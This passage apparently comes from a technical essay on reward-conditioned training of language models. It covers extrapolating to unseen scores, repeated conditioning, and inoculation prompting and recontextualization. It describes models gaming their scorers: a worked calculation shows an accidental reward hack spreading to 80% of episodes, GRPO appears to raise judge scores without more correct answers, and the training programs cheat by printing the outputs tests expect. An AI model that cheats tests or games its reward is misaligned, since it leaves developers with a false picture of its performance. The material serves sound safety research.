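Staying close to the original model limits how much conditioning can improve it, as Quark's test without fresh samples showed. If the original model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, conditioning on the top 10% of its attempts raises that to at most once in 1,000.

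A user can try to get better answers by requesting a score that rarely or never appears in the data. Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5, although most scores in their data were no higher than 2.5, and found that this worked better than requesting a more typical score. The network must have learned that answers get fuller and friendlier as the score rises, and extrapolated that trend. Such extrapolation is not guaranteed to produce sensible answers. When given a score of −5, the same model responded to a question about time management with a request to write some Python code. It had apparently learned that very low scores go with answers to a different question.

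Conditioning on words can help a model combine qualities it has learned separately. Luo and colleagues compare this to asking an image generator for a banana surfing on the ocean. The generator doesn't need such a picture in its training data, because it has learned about bananas and surfing separately. A language model may likewise have few examples of code that a reviewer called correct, efficient and compact, but many that were called one or two of those things. How well it combines them still depends on generalisation, which the formula for an ideal conditioned model doesn't cover. Quark avoids the question by sorting samples into bins and always requesting a level that some of the data reach.

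### Repeated conditioning and optimisation pressure

One round of conditioning on the top 10% of outputs can make an output at most 10 times as likely. Repeating the process on fresh samples from each new model overcomes this limit, but it also removes the guarantee that the model stays that close to the original. After three rounds, an output can be up to 1,000 times as likely as it was originally.

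Sam Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, considers whether the safety benefits survive this process. He begins with an agent that imitates people's high-scoring behaviour. If those people never knocked over a vase, the agent is unlikely to do so, even if the reward ignores vases and knocking them over would save time. Their behaviour reflects values that nobody wrote into the reward. But the agent can't do much better than the best people it imitates.

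To improve further, a reward-conditioned model has to learn from its own attempts, as Online Decision Transformer does. Marks accepts that after enough of this, the model could treat breaking vases or cheating the scorer as both normal and rewarding. But he expects this to happen gradually enough for people to notice and penalise it. He prefers requesting a score in, say, the top 5% of recent ones to requesting a fixed high score or using a preference that grows exponentially with reward.

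A commenter on the post doubted that the change would be gradual, because a capable model learns about its environment and might need only one success to discover a new trick. It could then switch to the trick at once. Marks replied that the model learns to predict what happened in past episodes with a given score, not to search for the best way to achieve that score. If only one of the 10,000 episodes in its memory contains a hack, then 499 of the top 500 don't, and a policy that always hacked would predict those 499 very badly.

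Marks is right about an ideal predictor, but his example also shows how little time people would have to respond. The conditioned agent imitates the top 500 episodes, one of which contains an accidental hack, so it hacks in 0.2% of its next episodes. If 10,000 new episodes replace the old memory, 20 of them contain the hack, and those 20 make up 4% of the new top 500. The next memory contains 400 hacks, which make up 80% of its top 500, so in the third round the agent hacks in 80% of its episodes.

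Marks suggests drawing a fixed share of the data, such as half, from the original human examples. By the same calculation, the agent's share of hacks then rises from 0.2% to 2%, 20% and 100% in successive rounds, so the fixed share delays the growth by about one round. The growth would stop only if the agent's own episodes made up less than 5% of the data, which would leave the agent little room to improve.

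Luo and colleagues saw a feedback loop of this kind. Some favourable comments in their pool praised answers for being concise. When given these comments, the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer praised those too, and training on them made the answers shorter again. The average length kept falling, and the loss became unstable. After they removed comments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

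Other evidence from the same experiment favours conditioning. GRPO's answers later earned higher scores from GPT-5-nano than FCP's did, but no more of them were correct, so GRPO had apparently learned something else that raised the scores. Repeated conditioning thus put less optimization pressure on the scorer over a run of this length, although the shrinking answers show that it put some.

### Is reinforcement learning from human feedback already conditioning?

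The policy that maximizes reward with a KL penalty is the original model conditioned on good ratings, at least when the reward is the log-probability of a good rating and $\beta=1$. This could mean that RLHF only selects which kind of writer a predictive model imitates. Alternatively, RLHF may turn the predictor into an agent that plans its text to please the rater. The difference matters for Hubinger, who wants a trained policy to remain some conditional of the original model, because the safety arguments about predictors apply only if the policy is still a predictor.

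The claim that RLHF amounts to conditioning is partly testable, because two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other at the KL optimum. If training changes those odds, conditioning on the reward can't explain the change. Sinha and colleagues found such shifts in small policies, as did Dymetman, so real RLHF is probably only approximately conditioning. The approximation should be best early in training, when the policy has changed little.

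Passing the test would answer only part of the question. A predictor that imitates a highly rated writer and an agent that seeks high ratings could produce the same text on every training prompt but behave differently on a new kind of prompt, such as one where flattery would work unusually well.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting, a technique from 2025, uses conditioning in the opposite direction, by requesting the unwanted behavior during training. For example, a developer may want to train a model on a useful set of programs, some of which cheat by printing the outputs that a test expects. The developer adds an instruction such as "make the tests pass, even by cheating" to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model.

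This should help because SFT pushes hardest on the tokens the model finds least likely. If the model has a 1% probability of starting to cheat after an ordinary prompt, the push towards cheating is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the push is 0.1. Training then has little to change about the cheating, but the model still learns the programming that the instruction doesn't account for.

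This protection is weaker than that of good and bad tokens. When the data contain both kinds of label, a model that ignores them has a higher loss. An instruction that appears in every example doesn't indicate which programs cheat, so a model can ignore it without raising its loss. The protection depends on how well the model already understands the instruction and on the developer knowing which fault to name. Luo and colleagues' model gave bad answers only when conditioned on unfavourable comments, but it was trained on both kinds of comment and tested with a favourable one.

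In reinforcement learning, the instruction also affects what the model writes. A policy with permission to cheat will cheat more, and if all eight answers to a question pass the tests that way, the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. In Recontextualization, also from 2025, the model answers a prompt that doesn't invite cheating, but the training code computes the update as though the prompt had allowed it. If a cheating answer still earns a reward, the update makes cheating more likely mainly when the prompt permits it.

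The drawback is that the answers no longer come from the policy's own distribution for the training prompt. An honest answer may be unlikely after an invitation to cheat, so training on it changes the policy more, and the method loses some of the protection against forgetting that *RL's Razor* attributes to on-policy data.
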